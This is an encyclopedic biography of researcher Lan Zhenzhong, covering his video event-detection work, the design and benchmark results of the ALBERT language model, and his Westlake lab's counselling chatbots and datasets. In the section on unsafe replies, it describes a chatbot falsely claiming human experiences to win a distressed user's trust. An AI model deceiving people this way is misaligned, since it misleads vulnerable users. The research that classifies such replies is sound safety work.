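# Lan Zhenzhong: from Carnegie Mellon and Google's ALBERT to Westlake University and Westlake Xinchen

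## Education, video research and the move to Google

Lan Zhenzhong (蓝振忠, usually Zhenzhong Lan in English) is a Chinese artificial intelligence researcher who joined Westlake University in Hangzhou in June 2020 and founded the startup Westlake Xinchen (西湖心辰) in July 2021. Researchers know him best as the first author of ALBERT, a 2019 Google language model that reuses the same parameters in many of its layers. A language model is a neural network trained on text to predict missing or following words, and its parameters are the numbers adjusted during training. At Westlake, Lan turned to AI for psychological counselling and then to AI companions, which are designed for ongoing, personal and emotionally responsive conversation. This later work bears on the disputed question of whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at a human level or above,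 needs emotional skill as well as reasoning.

Lan received a bachelor's degree in software engineering and statistics from Sun Yat-sen University in 2010, according to the author biographies in *Strategies for Searching Video Content with Text Queries or Video Examples* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2016), a paper he co-wrote. He completed a doctorate in Language and Information Technologies in 2017 at the Language Technologies Institute of Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. That date comes from *Zhenzhong Lan* (2021), a profile for MIT Technology Review's Innovators Under 35 list. His regular co-author at Carnegie Mellon was Alexander Hauptmann, who led Informedia, the university's long-running project on video understanding.

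### Finding events in video

Lan's doctoral research was about video. People upload clips with vague titles or no titles, and a search engine that uses only titles cannot find them. Software can instead analyse the pictures and soundtrack directly, but this is hard because two clips of the same kind of event may have almost nothing in common as raw data. For example, one birthday party may be filmed in a dim kitchen and another in a park, both with a shaky camera.

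Search systems of the period first computed features, lists of numbers that each describe one aspect of a clip, such as the edges in its still frames, the movement of points between frames, or the spectrum of its sound. Since clips differ in length, the systems then condensed each clip's features into a list of fixed length. Finally, a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, scored each clip on how likely it was to show the event.

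Each clip yields many kinds of features, and the designer has to decide when to combine them. Suppose the event is a birthday party, and that three numbers describe the pictures and two describe the sound. Early fusion puts all five numbers in one list, which a single classifier scores. Late fusion uses separate classifiers and combines their scores, so 0.9 for the pictures and 0.3 for the sound average to 0.6. With early fusion, the classifier can learn that candles and singing together are stronger evidence of a party than either alone. But longer lists need more training examples, and a feature with many numbers can outweigh one with few. Late fusion avoids these problems but can't learn from combinations of pictures and sound.

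Lan, Bao and colleagues (2012) combined early and late fusion in *Double Fusion for Multimedia Event Detection*. Carnegie Mellon used the idea in the system it entered in an international contest two years later. For searches based on example videos, the team trained 94 classifiers on 47 separate features, added six early-fusion classifiers that each used a group of related features, and then combined the outputs of all 100.

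### The 2014 contest

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the contest, Multimedia Event Detection, every year from 2010 as part of its TRECVID series. Lan was the first-named author on the Carnegie Mellon team's 2013 report, *Informedia E-Lamp @ TRECVID 2013 Multimedia Event Detection and Recounting* (Lan, Jiang and colleagues, 2013), and one of 29 authors on its 2014 report.

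Seventeen teams finished the 2014 round, according to the organisers' slides (Fiscus, Sanders and colleagues, 2014, *Multimedia Event Detection and Recounting Task Reports*). They searched about 198,000 clips, or 7,580 hours of video, for events such as a dog show, a marriage proposal or someone tuning a musical instrument. Each event came with a written description, and the one for rock climbing mentioned ropes, helmets and the clink of carabiners.

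The contest had eight conditions, which combined two groups of events with four kinds of search. Teams knew 20 of the events months ahead and learned the other ten only a few days before the deadline, after they had finished processing the collection. They searched for each group with the text alone, with the text and some 5,000 background clips, and with both of these plus either 10 or 100 positive examples.

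NIST scored the results by mean average precision. For each relevant clip in an event's ranked results, it calculated what share of the clips up to and including that one were relevant, then averaged those shares. A search that ranks an event's only two relevant clips first and fourth scores (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75 for that event. The final score is the mean over all events.

Innovators Under 35 credits the team with first place in six of the eight conditions, while Yu and colleagues state that it led in all eight. Neither account explains the difference, but it may come from the scoring of the ten late-announced events. Fiscus and colleagues report that those scores changed a great deal once assessors had checked the submitted results.

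A first place was also a stronger result in some conditions than in others, because the number of competing teams varied. All 17 teams searched from ten examples and 15 of them from a hundred, but only six searched from text alone and five from text with background clips. Carnegie Mellon had its widest lead in the text settings, where it had the fewest rivals. Its contest report, *Informedia@TRECVID2014* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2015), describes the lead in the other settings as smaller but consistent. The team attributed its success with text to having more than 3,000 detectors for objects, scenes and actions, up from 346 the year before. The text searches were not fully automatic, because human experts decided which detectors matched the words of each query.

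The team credited its results in the searches from examples to better features and better fusion. Its fusion method averaged several rules for weighting the classifiers, because the team reasoned that no single rule works best for every event. On a validation set of about 24,000 clips, the method scored 0.419 with 100 examples per event, compared with 0.387 for a plain average. With ten examples, it scored 0.285, compared with 0.252. The system could search the full collection for an event in under five minutes on one workstation, largely because the team had compressed the features to 1/32 of their original size.

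### Skipping frames

Lan's most visible contribution to the 2014 system was its motion feature. Lan, Lin and colleagues (2014) describe it in *Beyond Gaussian Pyramid*, which they presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2015.

The best motion features of the day, improved dense trajectories, followed points through 15 frames and recorded how the picture changed along each path. Like most such features, they rested on subtraction. If X(t) is the video at time t and τ is the gap between two frames, the feature is

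f(t, τ) = X(t + τ) − X(t).

When somebody moves slowly, the difference between neighbouring video frames is close to zero, so the movement is not recorded. The Gaussian pyramid, which was image researchers' standard tool for working at several scales, blurs a picture repeatedly and so weakens a faint movement further.

Lan and his co-authors dropped frames instead, in a method they named multi-skip feature stacking (MIFS). They extracted features from the original video, then from every second frame, every third frame and so on, and stacked all the features before condensing them. A hand that drifts one pixel per frame moves only one pixel between neighbouring frames but four pixels between the first frame and the fifth. Skipping frames also lets the system match a slow runner with a fast one.

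They also gave a mathematical argument for using several gaps at once. It turns on the condition number of the feature matrix, roughly the ratio between the movements that register most strongly and those that register most weakly. When the ratio is large, a learning program needs many more examples to pick up the weak ones. Under the paper's assumptions, the ratio for a single gap τ settles around

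(1 + c) · exp((γₖ − γ₁) / τ),

where γ₁ belongs to the fastest movement in the clip, γₖ to the slowest, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Take c = 0, γ₁ = 0.1 and γₖ = 1.1, with the length of the clip as the unit of time. A gap of 0.1 gives a ratio of about 22,000, and a gap of 0.2 brings it down to about 148. But the longer gap yields only five features where the shorter one yields ten, and fewer features mean noisier estimates. Stacking both sets gives a ratio of about 330 with all fifteen features. So it keeps most of the benefit of the long gap without its shortage of data. The proof treats a video as a simple sum of unrelated signals, which real footage is not, and the measured results therefore carry more weight.

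Lan and colleagues tested the method on five datasets of short action clips. The scores below are mean average precision for Hollywood2 and Olympic Sports and accuracy for the other three, all in percent.

| Collection | Original speed only | Four speeds stacked | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMDB51 | 62.1 | 65.1 | 66.8 |
| Hollywood2 | 67.0 | 68.0 | 64.3 |
| UCF101 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 88.0 |
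| UCF50 | 93.0 | 94.4 | 92.3 |
| Olympic Sports | 89.8 | 91.4 | 93.8 |

Frame skipping itself added between one and three points. On HMDB51, for example, the score rose from 57.2 with the published trajectory method to 65.1, but 4.9 of those 7.9 points came from adding each feature's position in the frame and rescaling the numbers.

The high speeds were nearly useless alone. Using only every sixth frame reduced accuracy on HMDB51 to 15.9 percent, though a stack that included those features still reached 65.4. Using only every second frame halved the computation needed for extraction and scored 63.1, a point better than the full video, which made it the more attractive option for anyone short of computing power. On the much harder event-detection task, stacking improved results by about two points, for example from 34.2 to 36.3 with 100 training examples on the 2013 test set. That experiment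 took four days on a cluster of more than 500 processors.

Convolutional neural networks, which learn their features from data, soon replaced such hand-designed methods. The change was already visible in the team's 2014 contest system. In the workshop slides, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2014), *CMU Informedia @ TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection*, the best neural-network feature scored 0.332 on the validation set, against 0.298 for Lan's trajectories, although the network used only still frames and no motion information. Combined, they scored 0.369.

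Near the end of his doctorate, Lan also moved from traditional methods to neural networks. In *Deep Local Video Feature for Action Recognition*, Lan, Zhu and Hauptmann (2017) wrote that the traditional methods were being "gradually forgotten". Because a graphics processor could not hold a whole video, researchers trained networks on single frames or short snippets and gave each one the full video's label, even when the labelled action did not appear in it. Lan and his co-authors accepted that the network's predictions would be unreliable and used its intermediate output instead. They sampled 25 points in each video, took the largest value at each position of that output across the samples, and trained a second, simpler classifier on the result.

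This reached 71.7 percent on HMDB51 and 94.9 percent on UCF101, compared with 65.1 and 89.1 percent for frame skipping. Adding the frame-skipping features back in raised the HMDB51 result to 75.0 percent, so in early 2017 the older method's features still contained information that the networks' features lacked. Taking the maximum also worked better than much more complex ways of condensing the features, and adding samples beyond about 15 per video made little difference.

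### From video to conversation

After his doctorate, Lan worked for eight months at WiZR, a California startup that sold video analysis, and then became a research scientist at Google. Innovators Under 35 lists a combined three years for the two jobs, so he probably joined Google in early 2018.

Lan has attributed his move to WiZR, a natural employer for a video researcher, to a new interest in mental health. In the same profile, he said he discovered shortly before graduating that many friends and colleagues were suffering serious psychological problems. "This completely changed my course," he said. He went to WiZR to learn how to build a product from nothing, and during those months he began taking part in psychological counselling himself. That experience persuaded him that counselling needed some form of automation, and he chose Google to study how to build a system that could hold a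 conversation.

Xinhua's *AI chatbot offers mental health support for humans* (2021) gives a somewhat different version. In it, Lan was already working in the United States, at Google AI among other companies, when the idea came to him from seeing how many people in Los Angeles had poor mental health and how much support groups helped them. He wondered only later whether AI could do something similar. The two versions are consistent if the concern came first and the plan for a chatbot later. Both date from 2021, when Lan already had a counselling project to present, and his doctoral papers give no hint of the subject. The 2017 paper lists only problems in video as future work, as one would expect if the change came as late as he says.

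According to the profile, Lan's work at Google went into Google Assistant and many other products. His best-known result there was ALBERT, which came out of research on pretraining, or training a model on large amounts of unlabelled text before adapting it to a particular task. The profile dates the model to 2020, but it appeared in 2019. In June 2020 Lan returned to China to join Westlake University, where his new laboratory's first project was Xiaotian (小天), a counselling chatbot.

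## How ALBERT works and what it showed

ALBERT, short for "A Lite BERT", is a redesign of BERT, the language model for understanding text that Google released in 2018. In pretraining, BERT learns to fill in blanks from the words on both sides. Its developers then fine-tune it by training it further on examples of one task, such as answering questions about a passage.

By 2019, the usual way to improve such a model was to enlarge it, but chips were running short of memory. BERT-large, the larger of Google's two original versions, has 334 million parameters. Chips that train it must hold several numbers for each parameter, plus intermediate results for every layer. *ALBERT*, a paper by Lan, Goodman and colleagues for the machine learning conference ICLR 2020, named memory limits and long training times as the obstacles to further growth. An earlier abstract, which tf-transformers' *ALBERT*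 guide still reproduces, also listed "unexpected model degradation". The team had doubled the width of BERT-large, and the resulting model, with 1.27 billion parameters, scored below even the much smaller BERT-base.

ALBERT stores fewer parameters in two places, the vocabulary and the layers, and replaces one of BERT's pretraining tasks.

### A smaller vocabulary table

Both models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of about 30,000. For each token, the model stores a list of numbers called an embedding. BERT's embeddings have to be as long as the lists its layers work on, so widening the layers also lengthens all 30,000 embeddings.

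In *ALBERT*, a post on Google's research blog, Soricut and Lan (2019) argued for allocating this capacity differently. The word "bank" has one embedding whether the text is about rivers or money, and the layers determine its meaning from the context. So the layers need long lists of numbers more than the vocabulary does. ALBERT stores a short embedding for each token and expands it to the layers' width with a single shared matrix.

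If V is the size of the vocabulary, H the width of the layers (the hidden size) and E the length of the short embedding, a direct table needs V × H parameters and ALBERT's version needs V × E + E × H. For the largest ALBERT, V is 30,000, H is 4,096 and E is 128:

Direct: 30,000 × 4,096 = 122,880,000

Through 128: 30,000 × 128 + 128 × 4,096 = 3,840,000 + 524,288 = 4,364,288

The table shrinks from about 122.9 million parameters to about 4.4 million. This restricts the model, because each token's 4,096 numbers are now a mixture of the same 128 patterns, but it did little harm when the team tried it at BERT-base's size. The score fell from 80.4 to 80.3 on SQuAD 2.0, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about Wikipedia passages. It fell from 68.2 to 67.9 on RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions from English exams in Chinese schools.

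### One layer, used twelve times

The layers offered a larger saving. BERT is a transformer, the type of network behind most modern language models, and each of its layers has two parts. The attention part updates each token's list of numbers using information from the other tokens. The feed-forward part then processes each list separately.

BERT-base has 12 such layers and BERT-large has 24, each with its own parameters. If X is the text in numerical form and F₁ is the first layer, an ordinary 12-layer transformer computes

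F₁₂(… F₂(F₁(X)) …).

ALBERT has only one set of layer parameters and applies it again and again:

F(… F(F(X)) …).

At a hidden size of 4,096, the attention part of a layer has four matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about 67 million parameters. The feed-forward part has two matrices of 4,096 by 16,384, or about 134 million. One layer has about 201 million parameters, and twelve separate layers would have 2.4 billion. ALBERT-xxlarge, the largest version, runs twelve layers but has 235 million parameters, fewer than BERT-large.

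Soricut and Lan justified sharing parameters across layers by observing that the layers of existing models often learned similar operations with different parameters. But the layers were not fully redundant. At BERT-base's size, sharing lowered the SQuAD 2.0 score by another 0.3 points and the RACE score by 3.9.

To find the source of the loss, the team shared one part of the layer at a time and averaged the results over five tests. The model scored 81.6 with no sharing, 81.7 with only the attention parameters shared, 80.2 with only the feed-forward parameters shared, and 80.1 with both shared. Nearly all the loss therefore came from sharing the feed-forward parameters. Lan and his co-authors still shared everything, because that reduced the model to 12 million parameters, compared with 64 million when only attention was shared.

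Extra passes through a shared layer add no parameters, so the team could test depth separately from size. A model with 18 million parameters averaged 52.9 with one pass, 71.2 with three, 77.2 with six and 81.5 with twelve. Further passes made little difference, with 24 averaging 82.1 and 48 averaging 81.8. The team started most of the deeper models from the trained parameters of shallower ones, so the deeper models also had more training, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gain of nearly 29 points between one pass and twelve.

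### Sentences in the wrong order

Besides filling in blanks, BERT is pretrained on next-sentence prediction, in which it receives two passages and predicts whether the second followed the first in the original text or came from a different document.

Take the sentences "Mei dropped the cup" and "It broke on the kitchen floor". A false pair for BERT might be "Mei dropped the cup" and "The central bank left interest rates unchanged". The model can reject this pair from the change of topic alone, without learning how one sentence leads to another. ALBERT's replacement, sentence-order prediction, uses the same two sentences for the true and the false example and reverses them in the false one: "It broke on the kitchen floor. Mei dropped the cup." The topic is now no help, and the model has to use other cues, such as what "it" refers to. (The real examples are longer passages.)

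The team pretrained three versions of ALBERT-base, one with next-sentence prediction, one with sentence-order prediction and one with neither. The model trained on next-sentence prediction reached 90.5 percent accuracy on that task but only 52.0 percent on sentence order, where guessing gives about 50. The model trained on sentence order reached 86.5 percent on its own task and 78.9 percent on next-sentence prediction, for which it had not been trained. The average over the five tests was 79.0 with neither task, 79.2 with next-sentence prediction and 80.1 with sentence order, a modest gain of about one point that required no additional parameters.

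### Memory, computation and speed

The small vocabulary table and the shared layer made a model of BERT-base's shape slightly worse, but they left room for much wider layers. The table below covers models that the team pretrained for 125,000 steps on Wikipedia and a collection of books. The average also includes a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a test of whether film reviews are positive, and an older version of SQuAD. Speed is how fast a model processes its training data, relative to BERT-large.

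| Model | Parameters (millions) | SQuAD 2.0 | RACE | Average of five tests | Training speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 108 | 80.4 | 68.2 | 82.3 | 4.7 |
| BERT-large | 334 | 85.0 | 73.9 | 85.2 | 1.0 |
| BERT-xlarge | 1,270 | 75.5 | 54.3 | 76.6 | 0.3 |
| ALBERT-base | 12 | 80.0 | 64.0 | 80.1 | 5.6 |
| ALBERT-large | 18 | 82.3 | 68.5 | 82.4 | 1.7 |
| ALBERT-xlarge | 60 | 86.1 | 74.8 | 85.5 | 0.6 |
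| ALBERT-xxlarge | 235 | 88.1 | 82.3 | 88.7 | 0.3 |

ALBERT-xlarge matched BERT-large with less than a fifth of its parameters, and ALBERT-xxlarge beat it by 3.5 points with 30 percent fewer.

But "lite" refers only to memory. A shared layer is stored once, but the computer still has to run it twelve times. ALBERT-xxlarge's layers require about 2.4 billion multiplications by parameters for each token, compared with about 0.3 billion in BERT-large. The measured difference in speed was less than eightfold, but BERT-large still processed training data 3.17 times as fast. The claim of faster training in the paper's abstract is true only between models of the same shape. ALBERT-large trained 1.7 times as fast as BERT-large, partly because the chips had fewer parameter updates to exchange.

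The team therefore compared the two models at roughly equal training time. BERT-large averaged 87.2 after 34 hours and ALBERT-xxlarge averaged 88.7 after 32 hours. The gap was wider on RACE, where they scored 77.3 and 82.5. This comparison is better evidence for the design than the table because it removes the advantage of extra computing time. It doesn't make the finished model any faster to run, and the team acknowledges that ALBERT-xxlarge requires more computation than BERT-large.

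The experiments also do not show how much parameter sharing reduced accuracy at the largest size, because the team did not train an unshared model of the same width. Such a model would have had about 2.4 billion parameters.

### The scores of 2019

For its final results, the team added the extra data used to train XLNet and RoBERTa, two improved BERT-type models from the same year. It also trained for up to 1.5 million steps and removed dropout, a standard technique that switches off random parts of a network during training to keep it from memorising its examples. Even the largest ALBERT models had shown no sign of memorising after a million steps, and removing dropout raised the average score from 90.4 to 90.7.

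ALBERT took first place on three benchmarks. It scored 89.4 on GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, where the best earlier result was 88.8. On SQuAD 2.0 it scored 92.2, up from 90.9, and on RACE it scored 89.4, up from 84.1. All three results came from ensembles, which combined the predictions of 6 to 17 trained models, depending on the task. A single ALBERT model scored 90.9 on SQuAD 2.0 and 86.5 on RACE.

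In its profile of Lan, Innovators Under 35 credits ALBERT with "a stunning 45.3% improvement" over the best model "without full-network pretraining". The figure comes from the RACE result, and the first quoted phrase comes from the introduction to the ALBERT paper. Soricut and Lan do not use the figure in their blog post.

ALBERT's accuracy of 89.4 percent was 45.3 percentage points above the 2017 baseline of 44.1, slightly more than double. The baseline comes from *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the test, built at Carnegie Mellon from nearly 28,000 passages and 98,000 questions. Their best program, the Gated-Attention Reader, started with ready-made embeddings for single words and learned everything else from the exam questions. Random guessing scored 24.9 and paid online workers scored 73.3. Lai and colleagues put the ceiling at 94.5, the share of questions that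 had one clear answer.

The arithmetic is right, and the profile names the kind of baseline, but the number covers two years of progress by the whole field. BERT-large had already raised the score from 44.1 to 72.0, and RoBERTa had raised it to 83.2. ALBERT's ensemble added the last 6.2 points. RoBERTa's score came from a single model, so the fairer comparison is with the single ALBERT model, which scored 3.3 points higher. The blog post makes the lead look larger because Soricut and Lan compare ALBERT's 89.4 with the single-model scores of XLNet and RoBERTa without mentioning that it came from an ensemble.

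### Six authors

According to the same profile, Lan "invented" ALBERT. He is the first of the paper's six authors, followed by Mingda Chen, Sebastian Goodman, Kevin Gimpel, Piyush Sharma and Radu Soricut. Chen and Gimpel were at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago and the other four at Google Research. In machine learning, the first author has usually done the largest share of the work, and Lan also wrote the blog post with Soricut, so he has a good claim to be the model's main developer, though not its sole inventor.

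According to a footnote in the paper, Chen worked on ALBERT as an intern at Google Research and drove the data processing and the evaluations on downstream tasks, meaning the tests that follow pretraining. This was much of the work behind the tables of results. The ICLR website lists Chen last, which could mislead readers who don't check the paper.

### After BERT

Other researchers soon beat ALBERT's scores and weakened one of the reasons for its design. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), a team at the chip company NVIDIA changed the order of two standard operations inside each BERT layer, and larger models then trained normally without sharing parameters. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, the same shape as the BERT-xlarge that had failed for Lan's team, scored 87.3 on RACE, and one with 3.9 billion scored 89.5. The degradation thus came from the layer design and could be fixed without sharing.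 Still, ALBERT's single model came within 0.8 points of the 1.3-billion-parameter model with less than a fifth of the parameters, although it processed three times as much text in pretraining.

Google released a second version of ALBERT around the start of 2020, along with Chinese models. A group of Chinese developers, thanked in the paper, had already published their own Chinese versions. 十三 (2020), in *谷歌ALBERT模型V2+中文版来了*, reported for the technology outlet QbitAI that the new training recipe clearly improved the three smaller sizes, while the largest was slightly worse than before. Google had trained the largest model for 3 million steps instead of 1.5 million, with less tuning of its settings.

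A university team found similarly small returns from long training. In *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020) pretrained ALBERT-base to study how a language model develops. They chose it because they needed to store 1,000 snapshots of the model. The run took eight days and cost about $700. After a quarter of the training, the model scored 80.2 on GLUE, and its score never rose above 81.5.

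By then the field was turning to generative models such as OpenAI's GPT series, which predict the next word and can carry out many tasks from written instructions alone. BERT-type models need fine-tuning for each task and are poorly suited to writing text. They remain useful for narrower jobs such as sorting documents and search, where a small model is cheap to run. Hugging Face's *ALBERT* documentation shows that the company's widely used software library still supports the model. ALBERT's scores have since been surpassed. Wizwand's *Reading Comprehension on RACE (Generic Score)* lists general-purpose models from 2026 that score 90 to 91 without any worked examples, whereas ALBERT was first trained on tens of thousands of RACE questions.

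Parameter sharing has remained in use longer, mostly in what researchers now call looped or recursive transformers. Before ALBERT, Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues had applied one layer repeatedly in their 2018 Universal Transformer. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) treats that model as a direct ancestor of today's looped models and ALBERT as a related case. *Looped World Models* (2026) describes ALBERT more specifically, as showing that sharing parameters across all layers was practical in models of BERT's size.

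Lan's team shared parameters to save memory and used the saved memory to make the model wider, while developers of newer looped models want more computation from the same parameters, especially for problems that take several steps of reasoning. *Looped World Models* cites Ouro, a family of looped language models from 2025 that went through the full training process of a modern chatbot and made two to three times better use of their parameters. *Tying the Loop* (2026) cites another 2025 result: on reasoning tasks, a model that runs a few layers several times nearly matches an ordinary model that runs the same total number of separate layers once each.

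Researchers have also loosened ALBERT's strict sharing. *Block Recursive Transformers for Structured Parameter Sharing* (2026) cites ALBERT and describes a weakness in reusing a single layer, since different depths of a network may need to do different work. It instead repeats a block of different layers, so that layers A and B run in the order A, B, A, B. Another common design, used in *Hyperloop Transformers* (2026), gives the beginning and end of the network their own layers and loops only the middle.

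A third approach keeps the shared layer and adds a small set of extra parameters for each pass. *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026) trains these parameters together with the shared ones from the start. It keeps each set small because a full set for every pass would turn the model back into an ordinary transformer. ALBERT's layer has no such parameters and receives no signal of which pass it is on. That may be one reason Lan's team gained nothing from going beyond 24 passes, though none of these papers tests the explanation on ALBERT.

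## The Westlake laboratory and AI for psychological counselling

Lan's Deep Learning Laboratory is a small group in Westlake's School of Engineering. Its *Lab Members* page lists Lan as director, along with three postdoctoral researchers, seven doctoral students and eight alumni. The lab studies large language models, multimodal learning (which combines text with images or sound), dialogue systems and AI for mental health. Huachuan Qiu, the first author of the three main projects described below, earned a doctorate there in 2025 and stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher.

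### Xiaotian and Xinling

Before designing the chatbot Xiaotian, Lan asked patients and professionals what people with psychological problems need most. According to Xinhua, the answer was timely, professional and inclusive help. Counsellors are scarce, many people cannot afford them, and a breakdown can come at any hour. Lan formed one team of engineers and another of counsellors, some of them experienced in trauma, narrative therapy or family therapy. The teams tested a first version of Xiaotian on campus in September 2020, three months after Lan's arrival.

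Xiaotian ran inside the messaging app WeChat and accepted text and voice messages. An empathy module was meant to recognise the user's emotions so that the replies would sound warm. A long-term memory stored what each user had said. The program also continually assessed its own support and used the results to steer the conversation. If it could not solve a problem, it called in a human counsellor. It recommended a psychiatric hospital to users with signs of serious illness and had separate crisis measures for emergencies.

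Xinhua's article reports no tests of these functions, and at least one, long-term memory, was unfinished. Innovators Under 35 lists it among Lan's ongoing research in 2021. Lan wanted a system to recall what someone had told it a couple of days earlier. The profile also mentions pilot programmes that used ALBERT in mental health settings. Lan hoped to add image and video processing later so that the virtual therapist could read gestures.

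In August 2021, more than 3,000 people had the Xiaotian app on their phones. The AI produced about 30 percent of the answers, and human counsellors wrote the rest. Lan said the app was still in kindergarten and needed more data. His goal was to offer AI counselling to up to 10 million people over the next five years.

Those five years ended in August 2026, and it is unclear how close Xiaotian came. Lin (2023), in the market-research brief *AI心理咨询*, reported that hospitals were using it, but that is little indication of how many users it had. The AI-generated summary of Caixin's *Can AI Therapists Read Your Mind?* (2026) names specialised products from JD Health, Cylingo, iFlytek and Lingxin Intelligence, but not Xiaotian. The omission is weak evidence that Xiaotian fell short, though one would expect a service with millions of users to be listed.

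Innovators Under 35 does not mention Xiaotian. It credits Lan's team with Xinling, a "semi-automated" platform for free counselling that had served more than 3,000 clients. The matching numbers and the mix of human and machine work suggest that the two names referred to the same service or to overlapping ones. In *Understanding Client Reactions in Online Mental Health Counseling*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023) describe Xinling as a platform they built for professional counsellors to hold free, text-based sessions of about 50 minutes. Most likely, Xiaotian was the chatbot and Xinling was the service through which the human counsellors worked.

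Xinling also supplied the laboratory's most valuable research material, 2,382 real sessions between 40 counsellors and 808 clients. Li and colleagues labelled 520 of them line by line. The counsellors supported their clients about four times as often as they challenged them, and only about 3 percent of the clients' messages were negative reactions. But reassurance could also fail, as when one client complained of always getting comfort and never any concrete advice.

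### Turning forum answers into conversations

Transcripts like these are too private to release freely, and training a chatbot takes many more of them. In *SMILE*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2023) therefore started from PsyQA, a public collection of questions from a Chinese mental health forum with long written answers. They gave ChatGPT one question and its answer at a time, told it to rewrite the pair as a conversation of at least ten exchanges, and kept the conversations that had at least five. The resulting 55,165 dialogues averaged 5.7 exchanges, well short of the ten requested.

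Before the rewriting, the team cleaned up the forum language. A program replaced "thread starter", a common way to address whoever opened a discussion, with "you". The researchers also searched for the word 抱抱 ("hug") and manually deleted the parts of sentences that contained it. They wanted to keep chatbots trained on the data from behaving like humans too often.

Starting from real questions made the dialogues more varied. The team generated 500 dialogues by each of three methods. The dialogues generated from an instruction alone contained 4,174 different tokens, those with an assigned topic contained 6,032, and those based on a forum question and answer contained 10,447. The original forum texts contained 11,785.

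The team then trained ChatGLM2-6B, an open Chinese language model, on the full collection and named the result MeChat. They tested the model by having it write the counsellor's next reply at 1,539 points in 50 real sessions from their counselling platform. Its BLEU-1 score, which measures overlap with the counsellor's actual reply, rose from 5.75 before training to 14.03 after. Three professional counsellors also compared MeChat's replies with the human ones in 100 cases and, by majority vote, preferred MeChat's in 36.

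In one example, a user wrote that a breakup hurt badly. The original model generated several paragraphs explaining the user's feelings and proposing ways to cope. The trained model, MeChat, generated a short reply acknowledging that breakups are painful and inviting the user to say more. Counsellors generally support clients before challenging them, so the short reply better suits the start of a session.

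Qiu and colleagues concede that overlap scores are a poor guide, because many different replies can suit the same message. A deeper problem is that ChatGPT was given the whole answer before it wrote both sides of each conversation, so the client could never take the conversation beyond what the answer covered. Gou (2026) later compared five counselling datasets in *Psy-Chronicle* and found that SMILE's dialogues scored lowest for both general quality and the working relationship between client and counsellor. OpenAI's GPT-4o did the scoring, and SMILE's 3.81 out of 5 for the working relationship was just below the next dataset's 3.84.

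Gou also points out that SMILE, like most such datasets, treats counselling as a single conversation. In practice, clients come back after things have happened between sessions, and Lan's work on long-term memory was meant to address this. Gou's dataset follows 100 simulated students through a semester, with 10 to 15 sessions each.

### Unsafe replies

A chatbot can harm people in distress even when it is polite. In *A Benchmark for Understanding Dialogue Safety in Mental Health Support*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) count a reply as unsafe if it does the person little or no good, a much stricter standard than is usual for casual chat. They trained a Chinese dialogue model with 2.8 billion parameters on real counselling sessions and collected its replies to help-seekers. Three annotators, each with a year of counselling experience, then sorted 7,935 replies into eight categories.

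| Category | What it covers | Replies |
|---|---|---|
| Safe response | Accurate, helpful and easy to understand | 3,658 |
| Linguistic neglect | Dodges the person's problem or changes the subject | 3,543 |
| Nonsense | Contradicts or repeats itself, or mixes up the speakers | 522 |
| Unauthorized preachment | Inappropriate advice, including on medication | 97 |
| Humanoid mimicry | Pretends to be human | 43 |
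| Unamiable judgment | Criticism or veiled insults | 41 |
| Toxic language | Open abuse or prejudice | 19 |
| Nonfactual statement | False or unsupported claims | 12 |

Suppose a person writes that they fail at everything and feel worthless. The chatbot replies that it understands, because publishers once rejected its novel and it kept rewriting until the book succeeded. The reply makes sense, which is the first thing annotators check, and it is kind and on topic. But it counts as humanoid mimicry because the chatbot never had that experience. The team objects that such stories win trust by deception.

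The categories are less clearly separated than they appear in the table. The paper's example of a safe reply to the same message includes the promise that with persistence "you will definitely succeed", which nobody can know. The annotators' agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Qiu and colleagues counted 54 percent of the replies as unsafe, although they write that most of the data is safe. Neglect accounted for more than four-fifths of the unsafe replies, and abuse for fewer than one in 200. A filter that detects only offensive language would therefore have missed nearly all of them.

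The team also tested whether software could sort the replies. After training on the labelled replies, BERT-base and RoBERTa-large chose the right category about 70 percent of the time. The 2023 versions of ChatGPT managed at most 48 percent, even when given definitions and examples, while a program that always answered "safe" would have scored 46 percent. When the task was only to separate safe replies from unsafe ones, the two trained models were right about three-quarters of the time. This accuracy is useful for research but too low to protect people in a crisis. The results for the rarest categories mean little because the test set contained only two toxic replies and two nonfactual ones.

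### Rebuilding real sessions

For PsyDial, the laboratory returned to the 2,382 Xinling sessions and looked for a way to publish them without exposing the clients. Qiu and Lan (2025), in *PsyDial*, a paper for the language-processing conference ACL, reasoned that most private details are in what the client says. Their method has four steps:

1. Compare everything the client said with 5,016 long forum questions and retrieve the three most similar.
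2. Blank out all the client's lines.
3. Give GPT-4o the counsellor's lines and one of the forum questions, and have it fill in the blanks.
4. Revise the counsellor's lines so that they fit the new client.

For example, if a counsellor says "So the argument with your mother is still on your mind", the missing line before it has to be about such an argument, and the forum question supplies a new story. Two counsellors also changed names and ages in the counsellors' lines. Experts then compared 500 rebuilt dialogues with the originals and found no private information from the real clients.

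The rebuilt sessions are much closer to real counselling than SMILE's dialogues are, at least in shape. Qiu and Lan give these averages:

| Collection | Exchanges per dialogue | Characters per client turn | Characters per counsellor turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real Xinling sessions | 38.7 | 32.7 | 24.3 |
| SMILE | 5.7 | 56.9 | 106.3 |
| PsyDial | 37.8 | 33.7 | 31.1 |

Real clients write more than their counsellors, who mostly listen. In SMILE, the counsellor writes nearly twice as much as the client. PsyDial restores the balance found in real sessions, but with a smaller vocabulary. Its clients use 21,723 different words, down from 41,231 in the real sessions, and its counsellors use 16,421, down from 25,100.

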